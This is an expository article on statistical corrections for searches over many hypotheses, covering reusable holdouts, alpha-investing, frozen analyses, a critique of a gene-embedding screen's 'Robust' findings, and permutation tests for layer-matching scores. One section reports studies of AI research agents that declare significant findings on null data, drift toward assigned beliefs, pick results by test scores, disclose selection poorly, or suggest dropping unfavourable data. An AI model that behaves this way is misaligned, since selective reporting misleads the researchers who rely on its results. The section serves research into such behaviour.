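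|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 measures, original data | 1.87 | 64% |
| One refinement of it, same data | 1.68 | 51% |
| Best of three refinements, same data | 2.05 | 75% |
| The chosen refinement, fresh data | 0 | 5% |

The refined measure passes about half the time on the same data because it keeps most of the luck that made the original the winner, and that luck disappears on fresh data. If the researcher tries three refinements on the same data and keeps the best, the one kept scores even higher on average than the original. An improvement like the one from H116 to H123 can therefore happen without any real effect, although real effects can also grow when a researcher measures them better.

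### Keeping a dataset out of the search

The simplest remedy is to set a dataset aside before the search begins and use it only once, to test a few selected hypotheses after fixing every detail of their tests. If a hypothesis fails, the researcher can't adjust it and test it again on the same data, because that data would then become part of the search.

Whether data count as fresh depends on how a chance result arose. Testing on kidney tissue, which Kendiukhov's loop never searched, would protect against a pattern that arose by chance in the lung and immune cells. It would protect less against a chance match between scGPT's general arrangement of genes and the pairs listed in TRRUST, since the network and the database would be the same as before. A stricter test would use regulatory pairs from new experiments or a network trained from scratch on other cells.

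Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to consult the reserved data many times in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The analyst never sees these data directly and instead submits each measure to a program called Thresholdout:

1. The program scores the measure on both the training data and the reserved data.
2. If the two scores are close, it returns only the training score, which the analyst could have calculated anyway.
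3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the reserved-data score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget. The program also adds noise to the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.01, if a measure shows a gain of 0.030 in the training data and 0.027 in the reserved data, the analyst receives 0.030. If the gain in the reserved data is only 0.004, the analyst receives roughly 0.004, which reveals that the measure was overfitted but little about the quirks of the reserved data. The guarantee holds for a very large number of questions but only a limited number of these corrections.

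The paper's simulation used 10,000 random features, none of which could predict the labels, with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 reserved examples. The simulated analyst kept up to 500 features that correlated at least slightly with the labels, in the same direction, in both datasets. About 5% of the features would meet that condition by chance. A classifier built from 500 of them scored about 63% on the reserved data, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

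This guarantee would be hard to use in a screen of gene embeddings because it applies to averages over many independent examples. Kendiukhov's experiments usually had a few hundred genes, and the gene pairs overlap, so they are not independent.

### Spending an error budget over a sequence

A researcher who runs tests one at a time, without knowing how many there will be, can't use Bonferroni's or Benjamini and Hochberg's method in the ordinary way. Foster and Stine's alpha-investing (2008) instead gives the researcher a budget of permitted error. The researcher chooses a significance level *a* for each test before running it. The budget falls by *a*/(1 − *a*) if the test doesn't reject its null hypothesis and rises by a fixed amount if it does.

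Suppose the budget starts at 0.0475 and the reward is 0.05. A first test at level 0.02 fails, which reduces the budget by 0.0204 to 0.0271. A second test at 0.01 succeeds, and the reward raises the budget to 0.0771. A third test at 0.03 fails, leaving 0.0462. The researcher can continue as long as the budget covers the deduction for a failed test. With these settings, the method keeps the expected number of false positives at or below 5% of the sum of the expected number of findings and 0.95. This guarantee is close to false discovery rate control but not identical to it. Later methods, such as LORD and SAFFRON, control the false discovery rate itself when the p-values are independent.

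The order of the tests matters here because discoveries add to the error budget for later tests. A researcher who starts with the most plausible hypotheses will probably gain enough budget to test the speculative ones, while a long run of early tests without a discovery leaves very little.

These methods let earlier results influence both the next hypothesis and its significance level. But they require that, given those results, a true null hypothesis still has at most the stated chance of passing. The refinement in the table above violates this requirement because it has a 51% chance of passing at the 5% level. Each false finding would also increase the alpha available for later tests. Applying alpha-investing to Kendiukhov's p-values in the order he obtained them would therefore not correct for the search. Alpha-investing could work if each round used new cells and new regulatory pairs,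 but that would take far more data than the screen had.

### Freezing the primary analysis

Freezing an analysis means fixing the hypothesis, the measure and the criterion for success before seeing the data that will test them. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a platform that builds this step into brain-imaging research by AI agents. Before an analysis runs, the platform records the question, the allowed alternatives and the success criteria on a "commitment card", along with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change.

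One of their studies used TRIBE v2, a network that predicts human brain responses to video, sound and language. An agent using the platform searched 15 pairs of sound categories for changes between the network's early and late layers. The pair with the largest change, tools and voices, gave inconsistent results across sound collections. The agent proposed the third-ranked pair, speech and tools, and a researcher approved it and froze the analysis.

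The frozen analysis then did well on three new sets of 48 sounds. In 11 of 12 comparisons, speech and tools were closer together in the later layers. But the new sounds came from the same four collections as the original ones. With four collections that the search had never used, the average change was −0.20, compared with −0.45 to −0.69 in the three earlier sets. The primary test had p = 0.13, which was above the study's limit of 0.025 even before Holm's correction raised it to 0.40. The other three planned tests also failed. Chen and colleagues recorded the result as inconclusive.

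The same agent also studied TRIBE in a separate session without the platform. Summary representations, which compress each sound's features, gave a positive result in the first set of sounds (p = 0.016) and again in a second subset (p = 0.0002). The primary representation, which the agent was supposed to freeze in advance, reproduced neither result (p = 0.78 and 0.25). A paper that reported only the summary representations could have presented the two positive results as a significant finding and its successful replication. The session ended as a technical failure because it had not met its own conditions for freezing the representation and keeping new data separate, so its results neither confirm an effect nor reliably rule one out. Chen and colleagues caution that the two sessions also differed in their prompts and human involvement, so comparing them can't isolate the platform's effect.

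Freezing an analysis after a search does not remove the effects of the search if the analysis is then tested on the same data. In another study, an agent using Brain Researcher evaluated 116 ways of predicting people's cognitive scores from brain connectivity. A researcher froze one of them and compared it with a reconstruction of a published method. The frozen method predicted better in all ten repeats (p = 0.006), but the participants came from the cohort used in the search, and the p-value does not account for the 116 attempts. When the researchers applied the frozen method to four other behavioural scores, two results had unadjusted p-values below 0.01, but none was significant after correction.

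Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, is difficult for a finished network because anyone can run it, look at the results and then write the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) makes this point about language models and proposes registering an analysis for a model that has not been released. For gene embeddings, a researcher could freeze the test behind H123 now and apply it to the next version of scGPT. The plan would have to be detailed, because researchers can otherwise make many choices after seeing results, including the model version, the number of runs per condition and which runs to exclude (*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, 2026).

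### Do AI research agents report selectively?

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four AI agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Asking for a compelling finding encourages selection, so the rates would probably be lower with a neutral instruction. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had chosen the family of tests after seeing the data.

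Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, observed how agents search through analyses before choosing one to report. They gave each agent one of two opposing beliefs about a research question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, reading the earlier results as it went, and then chose one of the 100 models to report. With four questions and 20 agents for each belief on each question, the study produced 160 reports.

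In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs obtained nearly identical results. Their results diverged over the following rounds, and diverged further when the agents chose what to report. For the immigration question, the final gap was 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes. One agent took a negative estimate as evidence for its belief, while an agent with the opposite belief took almost the same estimate as a sign that the model needed more controls. Both responses are defensible, which may be why 86% of the reports passed review by another AI model. Human experts also checked 40 of the reports, and a majority passed 31 of them.

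Miao and colleagues propose reporting an m-value, the probability that another defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. Reporting it can expose an unusual choice of analysis, but it doesn't protect against a chance pattern in the data, because most of the alternative analyses might also find that pattern.

In an earlier experiment, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how two automated research systems choose among their own results. The researchers gave the systems five candidate studies, ranked by performance on training and validation data. In half the trials, they reversed the test scores so that the best candidate had the worst test score. Test scores should not influence this choice, but when they were reversed, Agent Laboratory chose the best candidate 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%. The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate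 49% of the time, up from zero. Both systems used models that are now old.

Agents given newer tasks have also failed to report how they chose their results. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, summarise a case study in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed this only in passing or not at all. In their own check of 256 numerical claims from agent-written papers, about four-fifths of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, so searching the files for a reported number would miss most of these errors.

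The evidence is mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which reviewers read the agents' code and logs and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two cases can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that the task and instructions matter. In commercial product testing, by contrast, *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an agent sometimes recommended removing days with unfavourable readings when users wanted a positive result. The company now audits sessions for such requests and expects product launch decisions to be based on measures and test durations fixed beforehand.

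Readers are unlikely to detect selection from a finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, an AI reviewer that saw only the paper caught 32% of the cases in which a system had selected results by their test scores. When it also saw the logs and code, it caught 67%, and its false alarm rate rose only from 25% to 27%. Kendiukhov helpfully published the report from every round, which lets others reconstruct the order of the search. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose a central registry for all AI-generated hypotheses, which would also show how many an agent had tried.

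### Correcting a result by replaying the agent

Researchers can reset an AI agent and run it again, which they can't do with a human analyst. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how strongly the agent's choice of analysis depended on a favourable result. In their simplest example, an agent reports an analysis with probability 1 − p, where p is its p-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the agent reports the analysis half the time, and a reported p-value is at or below u with probability 2u − u². A reported test at the 5% level therefore gives a false positive 9.75% of the time.

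For a real agent, nobody knows this rule, so the researcher estimates it:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's original analysis on each.
2. Separate the subsamples where the p-value is at or below the reported value, u, from those where it is higher.
3. Restart the agent on subsamples from each group, and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. Call these rates a₁ for the favourable group and a₀ for the other.
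4. Calculate the corrected p-value as u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

If an agent reports p = 0.03 and chooses the same analysis in 60% of favourable subsamples but only 30% of the others, the corrected p-value is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.291), or 0.058. If the two rates are equal, the p-value stays the same. In a reanalysis of data on immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis throughout on data from a well-known minimum-wage study. An agent's own account of its restraint is therefore much less reliable than a measurement of how its choices depend on the results.

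The method assumes that the data consist of independent units, that the agent's habits are similar on smaller samples, and that the agent describes its own analysis accurately. Kendiukhov's screen would be a difficult case because its gene pairs overlap and each replay would repeat the whole 16-hour search. A replay would also have to reach H123 again through a chain of earlier choices, which might happen too rarely to estimate the two rates.

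## What the table of strong findings shows after stricter tests

Kendiukhov's preprint on the 141-hypothesis screen summarises the results in a table that begins with seven strong positive findings, all labelled "Robust". The table below gives his entries for each, along with the null model and tissues described in the preprint's text.

| Finding | "Effect size" entry | "Null-gap" entry | Null model in the text | Tissues |
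|---|---|---|---|---|
| H24: scGPT and Geneformer arrange genes similarly | r = 0.80 | p < 10⁻⁵ | not named | 3 |
| H123: signs of regulation match gene clusters | ΔAUROC +0.094 | 22/22 rows | shuffled signs, decoy motifs | number not given |
| H01/H03: loops among the gene vectors | p < 0.006 | 11/12 layers | feature shuffle | 3 |
| H91: several geometric measures combined | ΔAUROC +0.074 | 6/6 splits | not named | 3 |
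| H14/H44: stability of the loops | 12/12 layers | 3/3 domains | not named | 3 |
| H70: triangle defects | ΔAUROC +0.026 | 6/6 splits | random third gene in each trio | 3 |
| H116: earlier version of H123 | ΔAUROC +0.078 | 6/6 splits | not named | 3 |

These seven rows contain about four separate findings. H14/H44 checks the loops in H01/H03, H123 refines H116, and H91 includes the triangle defects from H70 among its measures. An error in one of these rows would probably affect the other row in its pair.

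The "Null-gap" column doesn't give the size of any gap. Six of its seven entries count how often a result passed, and the seventh is a p-value. A finding that beat its null threshold by 0.001 in all six domain-splits would have the same entry as one that beat it by 0.05. The methods section describes three seeds per tissue, but H91 is the only one of the seven findings for which Kendiukhov reports how well the seeds agreed.

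### Loops that disappear under rewiring

Persistent homology measures the loops in a cloud of points. It grows a ball around each gene's point and joins two points with a line as soon as their balls touch. If some of the points form a ring, the lines eventually close into a loop around an empty middle. As the balls keep growing, the middle fills in and the loop disappears. A loop's lifetime is the difference between the ball sizes at which it appears and disappears. Kendiukhov added up the lifetimes of all the loops among 350 genes.

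A high total can come from many short-lived loops, without a large ring. According to *A Universal Law of Large Numbers for Extreme Cycles* (2026), real data typically produce many loops, only a few of which are meaningful. A hundred loops with a lifetime of 0.2 add up to 20, as do 60 such loops plus one with a lifetime of 8. Kendiukhov found that the total exceeded that of feature-shuffled data by an average of 12.1 units in immune tissue and 12.5 in external lung. He suggests that the loops may reflect feedback circuits, in which one gene activates a second, which activates a third, which inhibits the first. To support that, he would have to identify individual loops and the genes on them.

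The table's entry for the loops, p < 0.006, is also too favourable, because the text gives 0.006 as the p-value at the best of the 12 layers in lung tissue. Nine of those layers had p-values below 0.01 and eleven below 0.05.

Part of the difference from shuffled data could be an artefact of when the shuffling was done. Kendiukhov reduced each gene's vector to 20 numbers but does not state whether he shuffled the data before or after. A trained network's vectors usually vary mostly along a few directions, so 20 numbers can keep much of their variation. Shuffling the 512 original coordinates first would scatter that variation over hundreds of directions. If the coordinates varied equally, 20 numbers would then keep only about a sixth of the variation. The shuffled cloud would be smaller than the real one and have shorter loops, even if the real one contained no rings. Shuffling after the reduction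 would avoid this.

None of the 24 tests against rewired graphs was significant, although the search refined the rewiring method over six rounds. This suggests that random neighbours produce about as much loop structure as the real ones. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours, but rewiring destroys that pattern, so in that case the real graph should have shown more loop structure than the rewired ones.

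Failing the rewired-graph test does not rule out meaningful loops in the gene vectors. In a graph built from points in space, two neighbours of a gene are often neighbours of each other, and the resulting triangles fill in many loops. Random links form fewer triangles, so a rewired graph can have many long-lived loops. The test may therefore be too hard to pass even for points that form a ring. Running it on artificial points arranged in a ring would show whether it is.

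Other null models might be more suitable. *Multiple testing with persistent homology* (2018) compares the data with random point clouds of the same size and density, and adds a family-wise correction. Another option is to test each loop separately. *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (2022) divides the size at which a loop disappears by the size at which it appears. The evidence suggests that, for loops that arise from noise, this ratio has nearly the same distribution wherever the points come from, as long as they are independent. *A Null Model for Mapper Subtype Claims* (2026) points out that the ratio could therefore give single loops a null model with no parameters to choose. Gene vectors from one network are not independent points, so the p-values would be approximate.

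The companion screen, which lists the loops among its negative findings, reports the same counts against both null models. The two papers may describe some of the same tests, but the companion screen used only immune cells, while the 11 of 12 layers in the 141-hypothesis screen come from lung. Either way, the papers reach different conclusions because they give different weight to the rewiring test.

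Kendiukhov reports the failure, marking it "Failed" further down the table that labels the loops "Robust". But the abstract cites the layer counts as evidence of "genuine geometric structure" and does not mention rewiring.

The separate row for stability adds little evidence. Kendiukhov varied the number of genes, the number of dimensions and the size of the neighbourhoods. He also tested whether loops persist when the analysis alternates between two non-overlapping sets of genes. The loops passed all these checks, so they do not depend on one convenient setting. But an artefact such as a difference in spread could be just as stable, and he reports no stability check against rewired graphs.

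### Alignment between the two networks

For H24, the combined p-value in the text, 3.17×10⁻⁵, is about three times the upper limit in the table. The result is significant either way, and the effect looks large.

Canonical correlation analysis finds some correlation even between randomly matched genes, because it searches for the directions that correlate best. With 320 genes and 20 numbers per gene, random matching would give an average correlation of at most about 0.25, compared with the reported 0.80. The distances between genes in one network also correlated at 0.75 with those in the other.

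Two of the paper's results on matching genes appear to contradict each other. H24's method, canonical correlation analysis, matched 72% of genes correctly, but Kendiukhov reports that 19 other methods matched fewer than 1%, when guessing among 320 genes would give 0.3%. This is probably because canonical correlation analysis uses the correct matches to find its directions, while most of the other methods had to discover the matches from the shape of each network's cloud of points. The two networks therefore seem to arrange genes similarly, but not distinctively enough to identify a gene by its position alone. Given the 72%, Kendiukhov's conclusion that translating between the networks is impossible at the level of genes is too strong. He does not say whether he measured the 72% on genes he left out when fitting the directions.

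H108, which compares the two networks' responses to perturbations, gave a correlation of 0.73. It passed in both lung datasets but missed its null threshold by 0.21 in immune tissue, the reverse of the screen's usual pattern. In H109, the repeat with more seeds, 2 of 9 rows passed. Assuming the rows are independent, two or fewer passes would happen less than 1% of the time if each row had a two-thirds chance of passing. Two or more would happen about 7% of the time if each had a 5% chance. The repeat fits chance better than it fits the first result, though overlap between the rows makes both figures rough.

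The companion screen also compared scGPT with Geneformer and found a raw cosine similarity of 0.825 between their gene vectors, but a permutation test gave p > 0.3. Both results can hold if the vectors share a large component, because mismatched genes would then score nearly as high as correctly matched ones. Canonical correlation analysis avoids this problem because it subtracts the average vector first.

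The two papers still conflict. One ranks alignment first among its strong findings, while the other calls it "partial" and lists it among the negatives. But the companion screen used a different measure and, it appears, Geneformer's fixed gene vectors from before the network has processed any cell. Its result is therefore not a failed replication of H24, which would require the same measure on new data. A p-value above 0.3 is also not evidence that alignment is absent. Together, the results suggest that the claim of alignment depends on the measure, which should be named whenever the claim is made.

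A stricter test of H24 would control for how active each gene is. Both networks learned from gene activity, so they might both place very active genes in one region and rarely active ones in another. Shuffling the matches among all genes destroys this similarity along with any other, so beating such a null would not rule out activity as the explanation. The stricter test could use the matching method from *Statistical Visibility of Curated TF–Target Regulatory Relationships* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared each known target with another gene that had a similar average activity and appeared in a similar share of cells. If H24 still beat its null when matches were shuffled only among genes similar in these ways, the alignment would have to involve more than activity.

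### Why 72 positive rows are not 72 pieces of evidence

H91 combines several geometric measures, such as path lengths, triangle defects and cluster membership, into one classifier of regulatory pairs. Kendiukhov chose the measures by fitting many models to random subsamples of the data and keeping those that most models selected. The gain was positive in all 72 rows (3 seeds × 3 tissues × 2 splits × 4 layers).

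If there were no real effect and the 72 results were independent, like coin tosses, the chance of all of them being positive would be about 2×10⁻²². But they all come from one network and one set of regulatory databases. If the 24 rows in each tissue always had the same sign, there would be only three independent results, and the chance would be one in eight. If the three tissues also always had the same sign as each other, it would be one in two.

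Real rows are somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that the estimates all have the same variance and that every pair has a correlation of ρ. The average of the 72 is then as precise as the average of

72 / (1 + 71ρ)

independent estimates. That is about nine if ρ is 0.1, and about two if ρ is 0.5. Kendiukhov does not report the correlations, but neighbouring layers of scGPT are so similar that a low value seems unlikely.

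The selection was still fairly stable when a different seed changed the sample of genes, which makes it less likely that H91 depends on a few unusual genes. On average, two seeds' selections had a Jaccard similarity of 0.65, which is the number of measures that both selected divided by the number that either selected. If each seed selected ten measures and eight were the same, the figure would be 8/12, or 0.67. The shared measures always pointed in the same direction in both seeds.

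Feng and colleagues count such results more carefully. They ran ten rounds of random matching for each of 56 combinations of experimental condition and regulatory database. They then averaged the results into 15 biological contexts, such as a tissue or a cell type, and weighted each context equally, so databases and matching rounds did not count as biological replicates. By the same rule, H91's 72 rows would become three tissues, two of them lung.

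### Large gains that failed

A confound can make every row positive, so counting rows correctly is not enough. H95 and H97 measured bridge curvature, which was positive in all 24 rows but passed in none of six domain-splits. Although its average gain was slightly larger than H91's, shuffled data often produced gains just as large.

This can happen when the null model keeps a property that helps predict regulation, such as coexpression. A measure that partly reflects coexpression could have a positive gain in every tissue, seed and layer, and more rows would only repeat the confound.

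The table lists the gains that Kendiukhov reports for several hypotheses, from smallest to largest.

| Hypothesis | ΔAUROC | Domain-splits above the null threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H70, triangle defects | +0.026 | 6 of 6 |
| H139, a measure of curvature | +0.031 | 6 of 9 |
| H91, combined measures | +0.074 | 6 of 6 |
| H116, signs and clusters | +0.078 | 6 of 6 |
| H95/H97, bridge curvature | +0.079 | 0 of 6 |
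| H123, signs and clusters refined | +0.094 | all tested |
| H111, a "finite-state grammar" | +0.112 | 1 of 6 |
| Extensions of H123 | up to +0.134 | 0 of 9 for the last two |

The size of the gain is again a poor predictor of whether a finding survives stricter tests. For example, H116 and H95/H97 had almost the same gain but opposite outcomes.

A weakness of that comparison is that the null models differed between hypotheses, and Kendiukhov does not name the ones used for H91, H116 or H95/H97. Bridge curvature may simply have been tested against stricter null models. Applying one fixed set of null models to every hypothesis would remove this doubt.

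The extensions of H123 are more informative because H123 itself succeeded. H124 added protein interactions from STRING, and fewer than half of the domain-splits passed. H127 added shared functions from the Gene Ontology, H130 replaced these with a graded measure of functional similarity, and H138 used a more elaborate set of Gene Ontology features. H130 and H138 had no passes.

If the largest gain, +0.134, belongs to one of those two, its null threshold must have averaged at least 0.134. Shuffled data could then match or exceed H123's real gain of 0.094. The added annotations helped predict regulatory pairs, but they helped about as much after shuffling had broken the relationship under test.

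### What H123 takes from outside the network

H123 already includes external annotations. Kendiukhov divided the genes into clusters with many internal links, then took the signs of regulation (activation or repression) from TRRUST. For each pair of genes, the classifier used whether they share a factor with a known sign and whether their positions in the clusters are consistent with that sign.

The baseline, H70, uses no annotations, so the gain of +0.094 includes whatever TRRUST contributes without the network. A baseline with H70 and the TRRUST annotations, but without the clusters, would isolate what the clusters add.

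The annotations may reveal part of the answer. Kendiukhov does not state whether the correct answers for H123 came from TRRUST or DoRothEA. The two databases share some pairs, which Feng and colleagues used as a separate test set. If the answers came from DoRothEA alone, the problem might be small, because Garcia-Alonso et al. (2019), who describe DoRothEA, report little overlap among the literature-based databases of the time.

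Errors in the signs are a lesser concern because, if random, they would usually weaken a real pattern rather than create a false one. *A logic-incorporated gene regulatory network deciphers principles in cell fate decisions* found conflicting signs for 207 of TRRUST's pairs after excluding those with no known sign. In the companion screen, 178 of 589 pairs had mixed or ambiguous signs.

The null models for H123 were well chosen for part of the problem. The sign shuffle kept each factor's identity, so knowing which factors TRRUST covers could not by itself produce a high score. Another null model used decoy motifs whose genes had similar numbers of recorded links, which limits the advantage of well-studied genes. H123 beat these null models in all 22 rows. This is good evidence that the signs matter, though 22 rows cannot be divided equally among six domain-splits, so some domain-splits must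 have counted more than others.

Kendiukhov considers the result consistent with scGPT having learned the sign of regulation, but coexpression might also explain it. When a factor activates a gene, the two tend to be active in the same cells, while a repressed gene tends to be active where the factor is not. A network that learned only coexpression could therefore place activated and repressed genes differently. Shuffling the signs would remove that difference, so H123 would outperform the null even if scGPT had learned nothing specific to regulation.

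Results from Feng and colleagues suggest that coexpression alone may be too weak to explain the whole gain. They measured how well coexpression separates known regulatory pairs from matched pairs, using the area under the precision–recall curve, for which guessing gives 0.5. The averages across their five measures ranged from 0.514 to 0.562. This evidence is only indirect, because the scale differs from AUROC and four of the five measures either treat strong repression like activation or ignore it. A direct test would repeat H123 while shuffling signs only among pairs with similar coexpression, but Kendiukhov does not report one.

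### The defence of the strong findings

Kendiukhov argues that his strongest signals "exceed every individual null family tested against them". These signals are H123's alignment of signs with clusters, the consistency between the two networks, and H91's combined measures. In his view, they fall short only when compared with all the null models at once, as in the strict audit, where the average margin was slightly negative.

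A measure's gain can exceed each null model's threshold on average across tissues and still fail a stricter test that uses the highest threshold in each tissue. Suppose a measure has a gain of 0.03 in both lung and immune tissue. One null model has a threshold of 0.04 in lung and zero in immune tissue, and a second has the reverse. The gain exceeds each model's threshold by an average of 0.01. But the highest threshold in each tissue is 0.04, so the margin under the stricter test is −0.01.

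This cannot happen to a signal that beats every null model in every row, because it also beats the highest one. H123 beat its null models in all 22 rows, so it would pass a strict audit that used only those models. The defence therefore holds for H123, which could fail only against a null model that Kendiukhov did not apply, such as coexpression matching.

Kendiukhov does not name the null models for H24 and H91 in the text, so a reader cannot tell which ones "every individual null family" includes. Kendiukhov also does not report coexpression matching for H70, H91, H116 or H123, which is again an important omission because this matching halved the gain from diffusion distance. H70 did survive a control that replaced the third gene in each trio with a matched random one. Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that H70's signal is independent of coexpression, but changing the third gene does not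 equalise coexpression between the other two genes.

The loops do not meet even the standard Kendiukhov uses to defend three other signals. They failed every test against rewiring, which is one of the individual null models. The table still gives them the same label as H123.

He published all of this, so he cannot fairly be accused of concealing failures. The strict audit appears in the same table with the verdict "Fragile", the failure under rewiring has its own row, and the text describes H95/H97, H111 and the failed repeat of H108. But this disclosure does not justify using one label for findings that passed such different tests, since readers often rely on the label and skip the negative rows.

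### Columns that would make the table safer to read

A better table would replace the single label with the results of each test. The version below covers two of the seven findings and uses only information from the preprint.

| Column | Loops (H01/H03) | Signs and clusters (H123) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in stated units | total lifetime +12.1 in immune tissue, +12.5 in external lung | ΔAUROC +0.094 on average |
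| Baseline | feature-shuffled vectors | H70 |
| Result against each null model | feature shuffle: 35 of 36 layer tests significant; rewiring: 0 of 24 | sign and decoy shuffles: 22 of 22 rows; coexpression matching: not reported |
| Strict margin in each tissue | not reported | not reported |
| Shuffles per condition | 20 | not reported |
| Sources behind the rows | one network, three datasets from two kinds of tissue | one network, one database of signs, number of tissues not given |
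| Agreement between seeds | not reported | not reported |
| Information from outside the network | none | TRRUST signs |
| Earlier results that led to the test | not reported | H70, then H116 |

The table should also list the rejected variants with the one that succeeded. If H124, H127, H130 and H138 appeared below H123, readers could see that larger gains came with fewer passes. Kendiukhov could probably fill many of the gaps from his published raw results. The coexpression-matched tests would need new calculations, but these could use the stored gene vectors.

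## Repeating the whole search on shuffled data and untrained networks

If a search follows a fixed rule, a researcher can repeat the whole search many times on data with no real pattern, then compare the best real result with the best result from each repeat. This corrects for choosing the best of many results as well as for chance in a single test. It is useful for comparing layers between models, because researchers usually report only the best-matching pair.

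### Do large models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one learned from images and another from text. To test this, they gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The more capable the language model, the more similar its arrangement of the captions was to a vision model's arrangement of the images.

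Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model should match which layer of another, so researchers compare every layer of the first with every layer of the second and keep the highest score. For models with 24 and 32 layers, this means 768 comparisons.

The two main kinds of score are mutual nearest neighbours and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is a global measure. Mutual nearest neighbours finds each item's k closest items in each model, usually with k = 10, and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. For each model, CKA subtracts the average vector from every item's vector, then makes a table of the inner products between all the items' vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors, and it is 1 if the tables are proportional.

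Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a model's width (the length of its vectors) and depth (the number of layers) can both raise similarity scores even when two models have nothing in common. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores could rise even if their representations are not converging.

### Why larger models look more alike by chance

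Suppose two models assign unrelated random vectors to the same n items, and each vector has d independent coordinates of variance 1. The true covariance between any coordinate of one model and any coordinate of the other is zero, but the estimate from n items has an expected square of 1/(n − 1). CKA sums these squares over all d × d pairs of coordinates, so the errors accumulate to an expected total of d²/(n − 1) instead of cancelling.

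A chance score remains even after CKA divides by the sizes of the two tables. For these random vectors, it is approximately d/(n + d), where n is the number of items and d is the vector length. With 1,024 items, the chance score is about 0.20 for vectors of length 256 and 0.80 for vectors of length 4,096. Real vectors have correlated coordinates, so they have fewer effective dimensions and a lower chance score.

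Width also inflates the score when the similarity is real. Gröger and colleagues prove that the estimate from a fixed number of items approaches 1 as the vectors get longer, even if the true CKA is, for example, 0.25. In very long random vectors, each item's inner product with itself is much larger than its inner products with the other items, so the two models' tables of inner products look nearly the same.

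The neighbour measure has a much lower chance score. If two models are unrelated, each of an item's 10 neighbours in one model has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among its 10 neighbours in the other. For k neighbours and n items, the expected overlap is therefore k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 here and doesn't depend on the width.

Depth matters because of the search over layers. Let M be the number of layer pairs and μ the average chance score. Suppose each pair's probability of exceeding μ by t or more is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ measures the spread. The probability that any of the M pairs does so is then at most M times as large. This limit is above 1, and so uninformative, until t reaches σ√(2 log M), after which it falls quickly. The expected maximum is therefore at most

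μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant, and 3 is large enough.

For independent, normally distributed scores, the expected maximum is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average with 144 layer pairs (12 × 12) and 3.2 with 1,024 (32 × 32). For correlated layers, the formula gives only an upper limit. Neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the actual inflation is smaller, and there would be none if all the layers were identical.

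### Shuffling the pairs and searching again

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeating the layer search on mismatched items:

1. Score every pair of layers on the real data and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image is matched with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
3. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
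4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K shuffled maxima. They used between 200 and 500.
5. Count the shuffled maxima that are at least as high as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1).

Shuffling changes only which image is paired with which caption. The vectors keep their width, and neighbouring layers stay as similar as before, so the maxima from the shuffled data include the inflation from both width and depth.

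The same shuffles can also put the scores on a common scale. If T is the maximum score on the real data and τ is the threshold it must exceed to be significant at the 5% level, the calibrated score is (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ. A model pair with T = 0.60 and τ = 0.50 gets 0.20, as does one with T = 0.80 and τ = 0.75.

An analysis has to take the maximum over layer pairs before comparing it with chance. In simulations with unrelated layers, Gröger and colleagues also tried calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result. That score still rose with depth, because taking the maximum again selected the pair that scored highest by chance.

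When the summary is a maximum, this is the maxT procedure that Westfall and Young published in 1993. It controls the family-wise error rate, because the best layer pair between unrelated models has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. Gröger and colleagues extend it to other summaries, such as the average of the few highest scores.

The maxT procedure handles correlated layers better than a Bonferroni correction because its threshold depends on how correlated their scores are. Suppose 144 layer pairs have normally distributed chance scores. The Bonferroni threshold is 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, regardless of the correlation. The maxT threshold would be about 2.4 if every two scores had a correlation of 0.9, and 1.64, the same as for one test, if all the scores were identical. In both cases, a layer pair scoring 3 standard deviations above the mean would pass maxT but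 fail the Bonferroni correction.

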